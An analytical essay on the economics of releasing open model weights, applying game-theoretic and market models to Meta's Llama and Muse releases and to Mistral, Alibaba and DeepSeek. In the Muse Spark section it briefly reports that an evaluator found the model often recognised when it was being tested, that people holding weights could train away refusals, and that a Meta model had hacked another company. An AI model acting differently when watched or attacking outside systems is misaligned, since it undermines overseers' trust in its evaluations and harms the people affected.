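Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat AI development as a game in which only relative position counts. Each developer has a position, a single number for its scientific progress, and chooses whether to open its model. Its payoff is

payoff = own position − best rival's position

The leader's payoff is its margin over the runner-up. Everyone else has a negative payoff, the distance to the leader.

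Opening a model raises the releaser's own position by an amount δ. Outsiders fix bugs, improve the model and extend it, and a good reputation makes it easier to hire researchers. Opening also raises each rival's position by an amount Δ, which can differ between rivals, because they can study the model and build on it. A release pays if

δ > best rival's position with the release − best rival's position without it

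If the same rival is best whether or not the model is released, the right-hand side is that rival's gain, Δ. Gains to anyone else matter only if they make someone new the best rival.

The following example uses invented numbers. Company A is at 100, B at 90 and C at 70.

| What happens | A's position | B's position | C's position | Releaser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases | 100 | 90 | 70 | – |
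| C opens its model | 101 | 93 | 75 | Rises from −30 to −26 |
| A opens its best model | 105 | 102 | Behind B | Falls from 10 to 3 |
| A opens an older model | 103 | 92 | Behind B | Rises from 10 to 11 |

When C opens its model, it gains 5 points from the community's work, while A gains 1 and B gains 3. C then trails A by 26 points instead of 30. When A opens its best model, it also gains 5 points, but B learns enough from it to gain 12. If A opens its older model instead, A gains 3 points and B gains only 2.

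Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers far behind have the strongest reason to open their models first. This depends on their assumption that leaders learn little from a weak developer's model, which is reasonable but does not follow from the game. The payoff rule adds another reason. C's payoff is measured against A, so B could gain as much as 11 points from C's release without changing C's payoff.

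C's release also cuts A's margin over B from 10 points to 8, although C remains far behind. A trailing model can therefore reduce the leader's advantage, and the leader can't prevent this by keeping its own weights private.

Releasing an older model is an extension of the game, in which each developer has only one model to open or keep closed. Mladenovic and colleagues allow partial openness and count open weights as an example. A half-open release gives half of δ to the releaser and half of each Δ to its rivals. If A half-opened its best model, A would be at 102.5 and B at 96, a margin of 6.5, which is still worse than 10. Releasing an older model does better only if the model's age reduces B's gain much more than A's. That is likely when B already has something as good but the wider community does not.

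Even then, A has to consider C. If C gained more than 23 points by building on A's older model, it would pass 93 and leave A with a margin of less than 10. A company without a good base model of its own could plausibly gain that much.

The game leaves out several things a company would care about. It has no revenue or prices, so a developer that destroyed its business by giving its model away would score the same as one that didn't. The payoff also doesn't count being overtaken by anyone except the best rival. If a fourth company, D, starts at 68 and gains 10 points from C's release, it passes C by 78 to 75, but C's payoff is still −26. The game also ends after one round of decisions, so rivals never use what they learned to improve further.

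The payoff suits a winner-take-all race, but in an ordinary market a company can do well in third place, or go bankrupt while catching up. The game also assumes that everyone knows δ and Δ, which nobody has measured for a real release.

### Cheap models and income from elsewhere

The commercial argument is older than language models. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) why large companies were paying their staff to write free software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company therefore wants its product's complements to be as cheap as possible, which happens when many sellers offer interchangeable versions. Spolsky called this commoditizing your complement.

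Microsoft helped make the personal computer a commodity by licensing its operating system to IBM while keeping the right to license it to others. Competing manufacturers copied IBM's machine, computers became cheap, and nearly every one needed an operating system.

The computer maker DEC used the same approach from a weaker position. *Laws of Tech*, an essay that extends Spolsky's argument, includes the programmer Eric Raymond's account of it. In the 1980s DEC's competitor Sun had more expertise in graphics and its own system for displaying windows on a screen. DEC feared that Sun's system would become the standard, so it funded a free alternative, the X Window System, and lent engineers to the project. Once every manufacturer had a decent free system, Sun's graphics expertise mattered less and manufacturers competed mainly on hardware, where DEC was strong.

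A language model can be a complement to advertising, cloud computing, chips or consulting. Suppose company E earns $10 billion a year from advertising and $100 million from selling access to its model, while company F earns $5 billion, all from model access. E releases a model good enough to force both companies to halve their prices for model access, and each sells the same amount as before. E loses $50 million and F loses $2.5 billion. If cheaper models raise E's advertising profit by more than $50 million, E gains overall, even without counting the harm to F. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and released Muse Spark Open, resembles E more than F.

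*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sorts developers similarly. A company that sells hosted models earns money by controlling access, a platform company gains if its model becomes the standard, and a cloud provider can profit either way. It adds that open release can be profitable partly because other people bear the harm from any misuse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise concludes that open models put pressure mainly on sales of the models themselves, so companies that depend on those sales are most exposed. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls the motive "strategic market openness" and expects openness to remain important in AI, or even become more so.

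Spolsky also described how the strategy goes wrong. Sun made most of its money from hardware and sensibly promoted free software to run on it. But Sun also promoted Java, which let the same program run on anyone's computer. That made Sun's machines easier to replace and left it without a product that customers couldn't get elsewhere. IBM had a similar problem. It published detailed documentation for its PC so that other companies would make cheap add-in parts. They did, but manufacturers also used the documentation to copy the whole computer.

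An AI developer risks repeating IBM's mistake if its release shows rivals how to build the closed model it still sells. The technical report could do more damage than the weights. A rival with a stronger model has little use for old weights, but might learn a lot from a training method the developer still uses.

### What an older model is still worth

A free model takes business from a rival only if customers will switch. Spolsky noted that office software had not become a commodity, even though a free version existed, because people were used to Microsoft's. Hard drives had become one because a drive from one company's computer worked in another's. Models sold through an API seem more like hard drives. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the balance between open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative price and ability.

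In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly models lose business on OpenRouter, where a customer can change models by editing one line of text. They reconstructed weekly sales and found that a leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took four fifths of the lost share.

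This suggests that a developer gives up little by publishing last year's model, because rivals will take most of its share anyway. But total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so a leading model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than it had soon after launch. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch, and large companies that have tested a model carefully probably leave more slowly.

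Developers announced a model's retirement a median of eleven months after its release, when it had about a fortieth of its peak share. Publishing the weights then would lose the developer almost no sales, but it would probably not hurt a rival either. The best open models were only about four months behind the closed frontier in early 2026, so most would be better than an eleven-month-old model. To put pressure on a rival, a developer has to release a model while it is still valuable.

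The pressure from an older model also depends on the task. In programming, a leading model's share of use halved in about nine weeks, but in translation it did not fall. Customers who keep using an old model for translation evidently don't need the newest one, so a free trailing model is more likely to be good enough for them than for programmers.

### The lead over other open models

*Open Sourcing GPTs*, by the economist Mahyar Habibi, presents a theory that combines revenue with the community's contributions, and compares it with what developers did. Habibi took 86 models with known scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and calculated how far each was ahead of the best open model at the time. Each additional 10 points of lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would release the model openly. Once Habibi accounted for the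 lead, the score itself made almost no difference.

For-profit developers were also 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to open a model. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely than other companies to do so, which made them about as open as non-profit developers with a similar lead.

These are correlations, and the lead and type of developer together explain only a little over a third of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, since a company that already plans to sell a model has more reason to spend heavily on making it good. The data predate DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest Chinese open models.

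Habibi measured a model's lead over the best open model, not its distance to the frontier. A model can trail the best closed model and still be far better than any free one. On Habibi's figures, the developer of such a model would probably keep it closed, because customers who can't afford the best model would still pay for it.

Habibi's theory explains this pattern by comparing two futures. A company owns a model and some products that use it. If it opens the model, it gives up licence fees, but outsiders help to improve it:

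next quality = current quality + own improvements + outsiders' improvements

A company that keeps its model closed can charge outside companies to use it, but it loses the improvements they would have made to an open model. Companies that won't pay use the open alternative and improve that instead. A company with a small lead can't charge much, so it does better to open the model and collect the improvements. Once the lead passes some threshold, the fees are worth more. Even then, Habibi finds that the company should charge less than would maximise its immediate revenue, because every customer it drives away helps to improve the open alternative.

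Medium-sized companies have the most to gain from openness, where size means a company's share of the products that could use such a model. A small company has few products to benefit from a better model and needs the fees. A very large one does so much of the work itself that outsiders add little, but even the largest technology companies seem to be well short of that size. Habibi found that IBM had applications in 25% of the technical categories covered by US patent applications on language generation, Google in 13%, Microsoft in 12% and Meta in 11%.

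The theory also predicts that a company's attitude toward the open community will change with its lead. A company with a small lead benefits from a productive community and has reason to support it, while one with a large lead would prefer the community to be less effective and may lobby for rules that restrict it. Good open models also discourage small companies from developing new ones, because free models keep getting more expensive to beat. Releasing a trailing model can therefore protect its developer from newcomers while putting pressure on the leader.

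Habibi's theory includes an open model that everyone can use but no rival developers, so it doesn't account for the risk that a competitor will build on the company's release. Mladenovic and colleagues include competitors but leave out the money, so neither work describes the whole decision.

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by modelling a developer of a general-purpose model that shares revenue with a specialist company, which adapts the model for a particular field. Opening the model loses the developer its direct revenue but improves its reputation and lowers the specialist's costs. A developer with a weak model needs the specialist's improvements and tends to open the model at least partly, while one with a strong model prefers to stay closed even if openness would greatly improve its reputation.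 Qiu and colleagues give the example of Google, which releases weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

### How much the community contributes

The best available evidence on δ, the releaser's gain from the community, is Habibi's study of what happened after Meta released LLaMA. Habibi compared how often two groups contributed to projects on GitHub: about 6,400 language-model researchers, and 4,800 programmers who worked on popular projects unrelated to AI. The study left out Meta's staff. Researchers' activity dropped in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the model, and then rose for several weeks. Habibi estimates an increase of 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period.

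The lower estimates come from the short period before OpenAI released GPT-4, which could itself have stimulated research. Researchers' activity had already begun to rise before LLaMA, and Habibi had no data on who used the model. In publicly visible work, the increase was clear only among academics. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is very uncertain.

More activity also doesn't guarantee a gain for Meta, because any company can read about the improvements to LLaMA that researchers publish. The releaser benefits more than its rivals only if an improvement fits its own models better than theirs, or if it can hire the people who made it. Some of what looks like δ is therefore also part of Δ. Mladenovic and colleagues treat the two as independent, which probably overstates the benefit of openness when the leaders copy quickly.

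### Harvest, defend or dominate

Openness can also make it easier for existing customers to leave. In the November 2026 version of their paper on the market for AI models, Xu and colleagues examine this with one customer, a company that adapts a developer's model for its own application. In the first period, the developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be, on a scale that includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. In the second, a competitor offers an alternative at the low fee.

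Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and gains experience that makes it cheaper to stay. But some of the published tools and technical details also make it easier to adapt the competitor's model. The customer stays if

k × Q ≥ η

where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η is the developer's openness. The developer has three sensible strategies. With "harvest" it opens fully, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the customer go. With "defend" it keeps the high fee and limits openness so that the customer stays. With "dominate" it charges the low fee, which leads the customer to use the model heavily and learn enough to stay even if the developer is fairly open.

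The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to values from one of their illustrations. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness is 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Profit from harvest | Profit from defend | Profit from dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

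When customers learn little, the developer can't profitably keep them, so it loses nothing by being fully open. When they learn more, the developer benefits from restricting openness to keep them. When they learn more still, it can be open again without losing them. A very open company may therefore have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident that they will stay.

A developer can charge for a model even when its weights are public. Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence and also sells a hosted version on its cloud, and IBM does much the same with its Granite models. Xu and colleagues leave out customers who run the weights themselves or use another host, though both options would limit what the developer can charge. They also assume that the competing models are about equally capable. Their theory is therefore better at explaining how openness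 affects customer loyalty than why a developer would release a weaker model.

### When a trailing release works

To weaken a rival, the released model has to be better than existing free models and good enough for work that customers currently pay the rival to do. It also has to be reasonably cheap to run, because customers still pay for the hardware. If most of the rival's customers insist on the best model available, a trailing model will take only the lower-priced part of the rival's business.

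To avoid hurting itself, the developer needs its closest rivals to learn little from the release and its own customers to have a reason to keep paying. A better free model takes more business from a rival, but it also competes harder with the developer's own products. A company that sells models can therefore safely release only a model that is better than the best open one but weaker than its own best product. OpenAI had that option when it released gpt-oss and kept stronger models closed. Open models are so close behind the frontier that this range is narrow even for a leader, and a company just behind the leaders may have almost no room. A company that earns its money elsewhere can publish its best model, because it has few model sales to protect.

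The rival also has to depend more on selling models than the releaser does. Otherwise the release starts a price war that hurts both about equally, and the company with more cash is likely to survive it.

Finally, the developer has to keep improving its models, because it can't take the released weights back. If its next closed model is late or disappointing, other companies can build on the free one until they match the product it still sells. It can put stricter terms on later releases, but others may have come to rely on the old ones. *Laws of Tech* gives the example of *Dungeons & Dragons*, whose publisher put the game's core rules under an open licence in 2000. Many other companies built products on them. When the publisher tried to impose a stricter licence in 2022, a group of those companies announced their own licence and said they would defend the old one in court. The publisher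 then backed down.

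## Meta's choices, from Llama 2 to Muse Spark Open

Between July 2023 and October 2026, Meta first published its best language models, then kept its best model closed, and finally began publishing older models while selling newer ones. Zuckerberg or another executive explained most of these decisions in public. Readers can check those reasons against how Meta's models compared with its rivals' at the time.

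### Llama 2 and its licence

Llama 2 was well behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2023. In Meta's paper, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.9 on MMLU, about the same as GPT-3.5 but far below GPT-4's 86.4. Few people who paid for GPT-4 would have accepted Llama 2 as a replacement, but companies that wanted to run a chatbot on their own machines now had a decent one.

The licence allowed commercial use, with two unusual conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies, including Google, Apple and Tencent, were that large, and the limit did not apply to start-ups that grew past it later. The other condition barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model.

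On an earnings call that month, Zuckerberg said that cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should pay Meta part of what they earned by reselling Llama. He did not expect this to bring in much money soon.

In terms of Mladenovic and colleagues' game, both conditions limited what rivals could gain from the release, while Meta kept the benefit of outsiders' work. The ban on using outputs probably mattered little to OpenAI, which had a better model of its own to learn from. It mattered more to smaller developers, who could otherwise have used Llama 2 to write training examples for a competing open model. Meta would have struggled to enforce the ban because distillation is hard to detect.

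Meta relaxed the ban a year later with Llama 3.1. Developers could now train other models on its outputs, as long as the name of any model they distributed began with "Llama". The largest version had 405 billion parameters, too many for most companies to run cheaply. Meta promoted it partly for training smaller models, a use the old ban would have largely prohibited.

### The business case in 2024

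Zuckerberg explained his reasons most fully in 2024, in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July.

Zuckerberg worried about depending on other companies. Stratechery's *Meta and Open* quotes his complaint in an interview that Apple had repeatedly stopped Meta from launching features on its phones. He did not want a few closed AI companies to have the same power over what Meta could build. Meta could have avoided that dependence by training its own model and keeping it private. But Zuckerberg argued that if Meta published the model for anyone to use freely, outsiders would build tools and improvements around it, and Meta would benefit from them.

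Zuckerberg had a precedent in the Open Compute Project, through which the company had published its server designs since 2011. Others adopted the designs, suppliers made more of the same parts, and Zuckerberg said the lower prices had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions or more on AI, so if outsiders found ways to run models 10% more cheaply, it would again save billions. Meta could save this money however its model ranked. But a rival running similar models could save too, so the savings would help Meta's budget more than its competitive position.

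The July letter also said that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not depend on selling access to models, so publishing them would not undercut its revenue. This was broadly true in 2024, although Meta wanted fees from cloud companies. Stratechery went further, arguing that Meta sells advertising around whatever people post, so it benefits from cheap tools for making content, whoever makes them. Meta therefore did not need the best model, as long as a closed model did not dominate the market.

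Zuckerberg also argued that publishing any one model gave away little, because competitors would soon match it. He was right about how soon, as DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks five months after its release. Still, Meta gave away a lot with a model that, in its own tests, scored 88.6 on MMLU, against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the 6ND rule, more than eleven times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

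Another forecast in the letter proved wrong. Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics widely panned them. Meta later admitted that some of its published scores came from specialised versions it had not released. The downloadable version did worse.

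Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI work. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Kahn reports that Meta offered some researchers pay packages, including shares, worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The following month Zuckerberg published a letter on "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already said in the April 2024 interview that he had not committed to releasing everything and would hold back a model if its abilities made release irresponsible, so the letter was less of a reversal than it seemed. In July 2025 Meta had no model near the frontier, so the warning could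 only apply to future models.

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and Llama 4 Scout 13. This one release brought Meta back close to the leaders, though Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at long tasks that a model must carry out on its own.

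Safety is not a convincing reason for withholding Muse Spark. According to The Decoder, Meta said the model lacked the autonomy to carry out the cybersecurity and loss-of-control threats it had tested for. The evidence on biological weapons is less reassuring for an open release, because although Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous requests on one test, people with the weights could train it to stop refusing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that the model often recognised when someone was testing it. Meta said this might affect the model's behaviour in a small share of tests but did not consider it a reason to delay the launch.

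The Decoder offered a commercial explanation, that Meta had to start earning back its enormous spending on computing power and staff. At first, however, Meta had hardly any model sales to protect. It used Muse Spark in its own assistant and gave only selected partners access through an API, which made the model harder for outsiders to use than rivals' paid models. Meta may have been protecting its methods instead. It said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, and it was already using the new approach to train larger models.

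On the day Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

### The return to open weights

By August Meta was selling access to its models more widely. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.2 launched on 5 August with a coding agent, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. On a "Contributor" plan, the prices were $0.10 and $0.20.

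Five days later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 15 gigabytes, small enough for a well-equipped laptop. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) says that the company distilled it from Muse Spark and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta kept the larger Muse Spark private.

Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, which argued that the greatest danger from AI is too much power in too few hands. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. The argument supports cheap, widespread access more strongly than open weights, since everyone could have such a lawyer through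 a company's app. It supports publishing weights only if people cannot trust the companies that run the apps.

Zuckerberg also took a different view of short leads in the essay. In 2024 he had argued that Meta lost little by publishing its models because rivals would soon catch up anyway. In 2026 he still thought that competitors copied innovations within months, but he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". These views can both be true, because a short lead is worth much more to a company that sells models than to one that doesn't, and Meta had moved towards selling them.

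Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon", and said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the next open release would be a version of Muse Spark 1.2, in the coming weeks. Meta released it nine weeks later. In the meantime, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open that model too. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's most capable models yet and offered them through an API.

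Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October. Meta gave it extra safety training because other people would run it without Meta's safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added, lowering its Intelligence Index score by about one point.

If so, Meta published the model about ten weeks after it began selling it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks. Muse Spark 1.2 never led the market, but on that timescale it still had some commercial value when Meta released it. By then, a better model had already replaced it in Meta's range.

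The new licence also showed that Meta now had more to protect. The last row of the table follows Lambert's summary.

| Model | Who needs a separate licence | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | Forbidden |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | The same | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Nobody | Allowed |
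| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Companies that deploy it and take in over $20 million a month | Unclear, because the licence's restrictions also cover outputs |

Specialist hosting companies were far too small to reach the Llama 2 limit, so they could sell access to Llama without paying Meta. The more successful of them can exceed the revenue limit on Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that other developers use such limits to get a share of hosts' revenue. Companies can still use the model internally for free.

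The licence's treatment of outputs is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay of two months earlier, in which he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

### Which explanations fit the record

The table sets each decision beside the standing of Meta's best released model.

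| Date | Meta's best model | Compared with the best closed rivals | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Far behind | Published |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | About level on Meta's own tests | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Clearly behind | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Close behind | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Behind Anthropic's best, similar to OpenAI's and Google's | Closed, with an older model published |

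The comparison for Muse Wonder is Lambert's and refers to standard benchmarks.

The change in Meta's business explains more about these choices than its distance from the frontier does, since Meta published a model about level with its rivals in 2024 and withheld one slightly behind them in 2026. In 2024 it gave up little revenue by publishing its best model, but by October 2026 it had an API and a strong model to sell through it. Model sales were probably still small beside advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter, according to PPC Land. To earn 1% of that at the standard price for output tokens, Meta would have to sell about 140 trillion tokens. Protecting model revenue therefore looks more like a bet on future sales than a necessity.

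A belief in openness explains Meta's choices least well. If Meta believed above all that everyone should be able to run the best AI, it would not have kept Muse Spark or Muse Wonder closed. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Yet Meta had published its most advanced technology with Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg may sincerely favour openness, and Meta has kept returning to it when it could have stayed closed, but Meta has not chosen which models to publish on that principle.

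Safety may have influenced the decisions, since Muse Wonder is more capable than Muse Spark. But Meta was becoming more open as the risks became more concrete. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

Meta may have released open models to push down its rivals' prices. That motive fits the Llama years well, when Meta had almost no model sales of its own to lose, but it is mostly inferred by outside observers. Zuckerberg spoke of avoiding dependence on those rivals, not of hurting them. The motive also doesn't explain why Meta stopped publishing its best models in 2026, when its rivals had far more model revenue to lose. One possible reason is that Chinese developers were already supplying strong free models, so Meta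 could benefit from cheap AI without providing it. Muse Spark Open adds only a little pressure on prices because better open models already existed. Meta's low API prices may add more, and they don't require it to publish any models.

Openness plausibly helped Meta recruit in 2023, when Llama made the company the centre of a large community of developers. But recruiting did not determine Meta's later choices. When Meta most needed researchers, in the summer of 2025, it relied on very high pay and became more guarded about publishing.

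Reputation better explains Meta's return to open weights. Osmani, writing in July 2026, understood why Meta had closed Muse Spark but said that for many people it "landed as a loss". Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and give the government a reason to support it. The publicity fits this reading, since Zuckerberg (2026) had addressed Wall Street Journal readers in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* two weeks before the essay. Releasing a small open model and an older large one can restore goodwill without giving away the best product. But if reputation were the only motive, Meta would probably have given the larger model a simple licence like Muse Glimmer's too.

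Kitson also connects the release of Muse Spark Open to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption was probably not a major reason for the release, because it excludes models that pose systemic risks, and the restrictions in Meta's licence make it doubtful that Muse Spark Open counts as open source.

Competition with Chinese models best explains Meta's return to open weights. It hardly explains the earlier releases, because American developers still led in open weights in July 2023. Lambert writes that by October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection AI. In the essay, Zuckerberg said that the United States and its allies should lead in open models. He opposed restricting foreign models and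 asked instead for looser American rules on training data and distillation. Those changes would also help Meta's closed models, so his political argument for open weights serves Meta's commercial interests beyond its open releases.

Muse Spark Open was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both released months earlier. Meta could have published Muse Wonder instead if its only aim had been to overtake the Chinese developers. Muse Spark Open may not need to beat the Chinese models to find users. Lambert observes that people adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. Lambert also estimates that the October releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

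## Why Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot released their weights

Meta could afford to give Llama away because it made its money from advertising. Among the other companies that released strong open models before 2026, Alibaba had other large businesses to support it, and DeepSeek had its founder's hedge fund. Mistral AI and Moonshot AI hoped to make their money by selling models, so their decision to give some away is harder to explain.

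### Mistral

Mistral started in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and the other two founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written Meta's LLaMA paper. The company had expertise and investors but no product, no customers and far less computing power than the American leaders. A good free model was a quick way for the company to show what it could do. Mistral released Mistral 7B in September under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, then a mixture-of-experts model called Mixtral in December. By then, eight months after the company began, its models were the most common base for new derivatives on Hugging Face.

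Once Mistral was well known, it could sell access to models it kept closed. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large through its own API and Microsoft's cloud, without releasing the weights. Mistral has continued to release some models' weights and withhold others, although the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview from July 2024, cited it alongside OpenAI as a company that had gone from open to closed. That same month, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, but only for research unless the user bought a commercial licence. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in 2025, then released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December.

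Habibi found that developers tend to keep a model closed when it is well ahead of the best open one, which fits this record fairly well. Mistral Large was clearly better than any free model in early 2024. By the end of 2025, customers could download Chinese models at least as good as Mistral Large 3, so Mistral gave up less by releasing its weights.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's cloud business rents out servers that can run large models. The company has published Qwen models in many sizes, from under a billion parameters, which is small enough for a phone, to hundreds of billions. A programmer who learns on a small Qwen model can use the same tools to run a bigger one on a rented server. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that Qwen users may send more business to Chinese cloud companies.

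Alibaba's strategy fits Spolsky's argument about complements, but it is unclear how much business its free models bring in. An American company that downloads Qwen will probably run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers and pay Alibaba nothing. The strategy makes more sense in China, where Alibaba leads the cloud market.

Alibaba also released Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max in September 2025 only as hosted services, so users could not download them. According to the blog Interconnected, keeping the most advanced Qwen on Alibaba's cloud brings in revenue and gets users accustomed to the platform. Programmers who come for the free models then have a reason to pay for the hosted ones.

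### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. The fund paid for DeepSeek's research until 2026. In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem, and that money never had been.

An interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, how the company could protect itself if it published its inventions. Two months earlier it had released DeepSeek-V2, which used a new design called multi-head latent attention to cut one of the main memory requirements to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which gained experience by doing the work. The company lost nothing by publishing, he said, and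 researchers enjoyed seeing others follow their ideas. He described openness as more cultural than commercial and said DeepSeek would not become closed.

Liang also hoped that other companies would build products on his company's models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human or greater ability.

A temporary advantage can still be worth a lot, which weakens the argument about temporary moats. Liang said in the same interview that copying takes time and money even when there are no secrets, and that this gives the chipmaker Nvidia a wide moat. But in 2024 DeepSeek was barely trying to make money from its models, so a few months of exclusive sales would have been worth little to it.

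By 2026 openness was costing DeepSeek revenue. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) reports that many businesses ran the free weights themselves instead of paying for DeepSeek's API. Rivals were also offering its researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and moving its V4 model from Nvidia's software to Huawei's had pushed the cost of one training run above $500 million. In June DeepSeek completed its first round of outside investment, raising about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang.

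Accounts of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked the following month, though DeepSeek has not confirmed them. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that Liang said DeepSeek's strongest models would probably remain open, a slightly weaker promise than in 2024. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (机构调研记, 2026) adds that he ruled out publishing a weaker model while keeping a better one in-house, which is almost exactly the policy Meta had settled on by October.

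Liang now also made a commercial argument, that anyone may download the weights but few companies can run such a large model as cheaply as DeepSeek. He said DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months, which he considered a reasonable profit. Since servers usually last several years, that is a generous return if demand holds. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that business customers are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue, and argues that they must be paying for the API, because the MIT licence lets everyone else use the models for free.

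He was not worried that competitors would use the models against DeepSeek, because he thought start-ups lacked the means and the will to do frontier research, and big companies had the means but were badly organised for it. DeepSeek was in between, which he called the "sweet point" for openness. In Mladenovic and colleagues' terms, he was claiming that Δ, the amount rivals gain from a release, is small. Moonshot is a counterexample, since it based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's published design, and Kimi became one of DeepSeek's main competitors.

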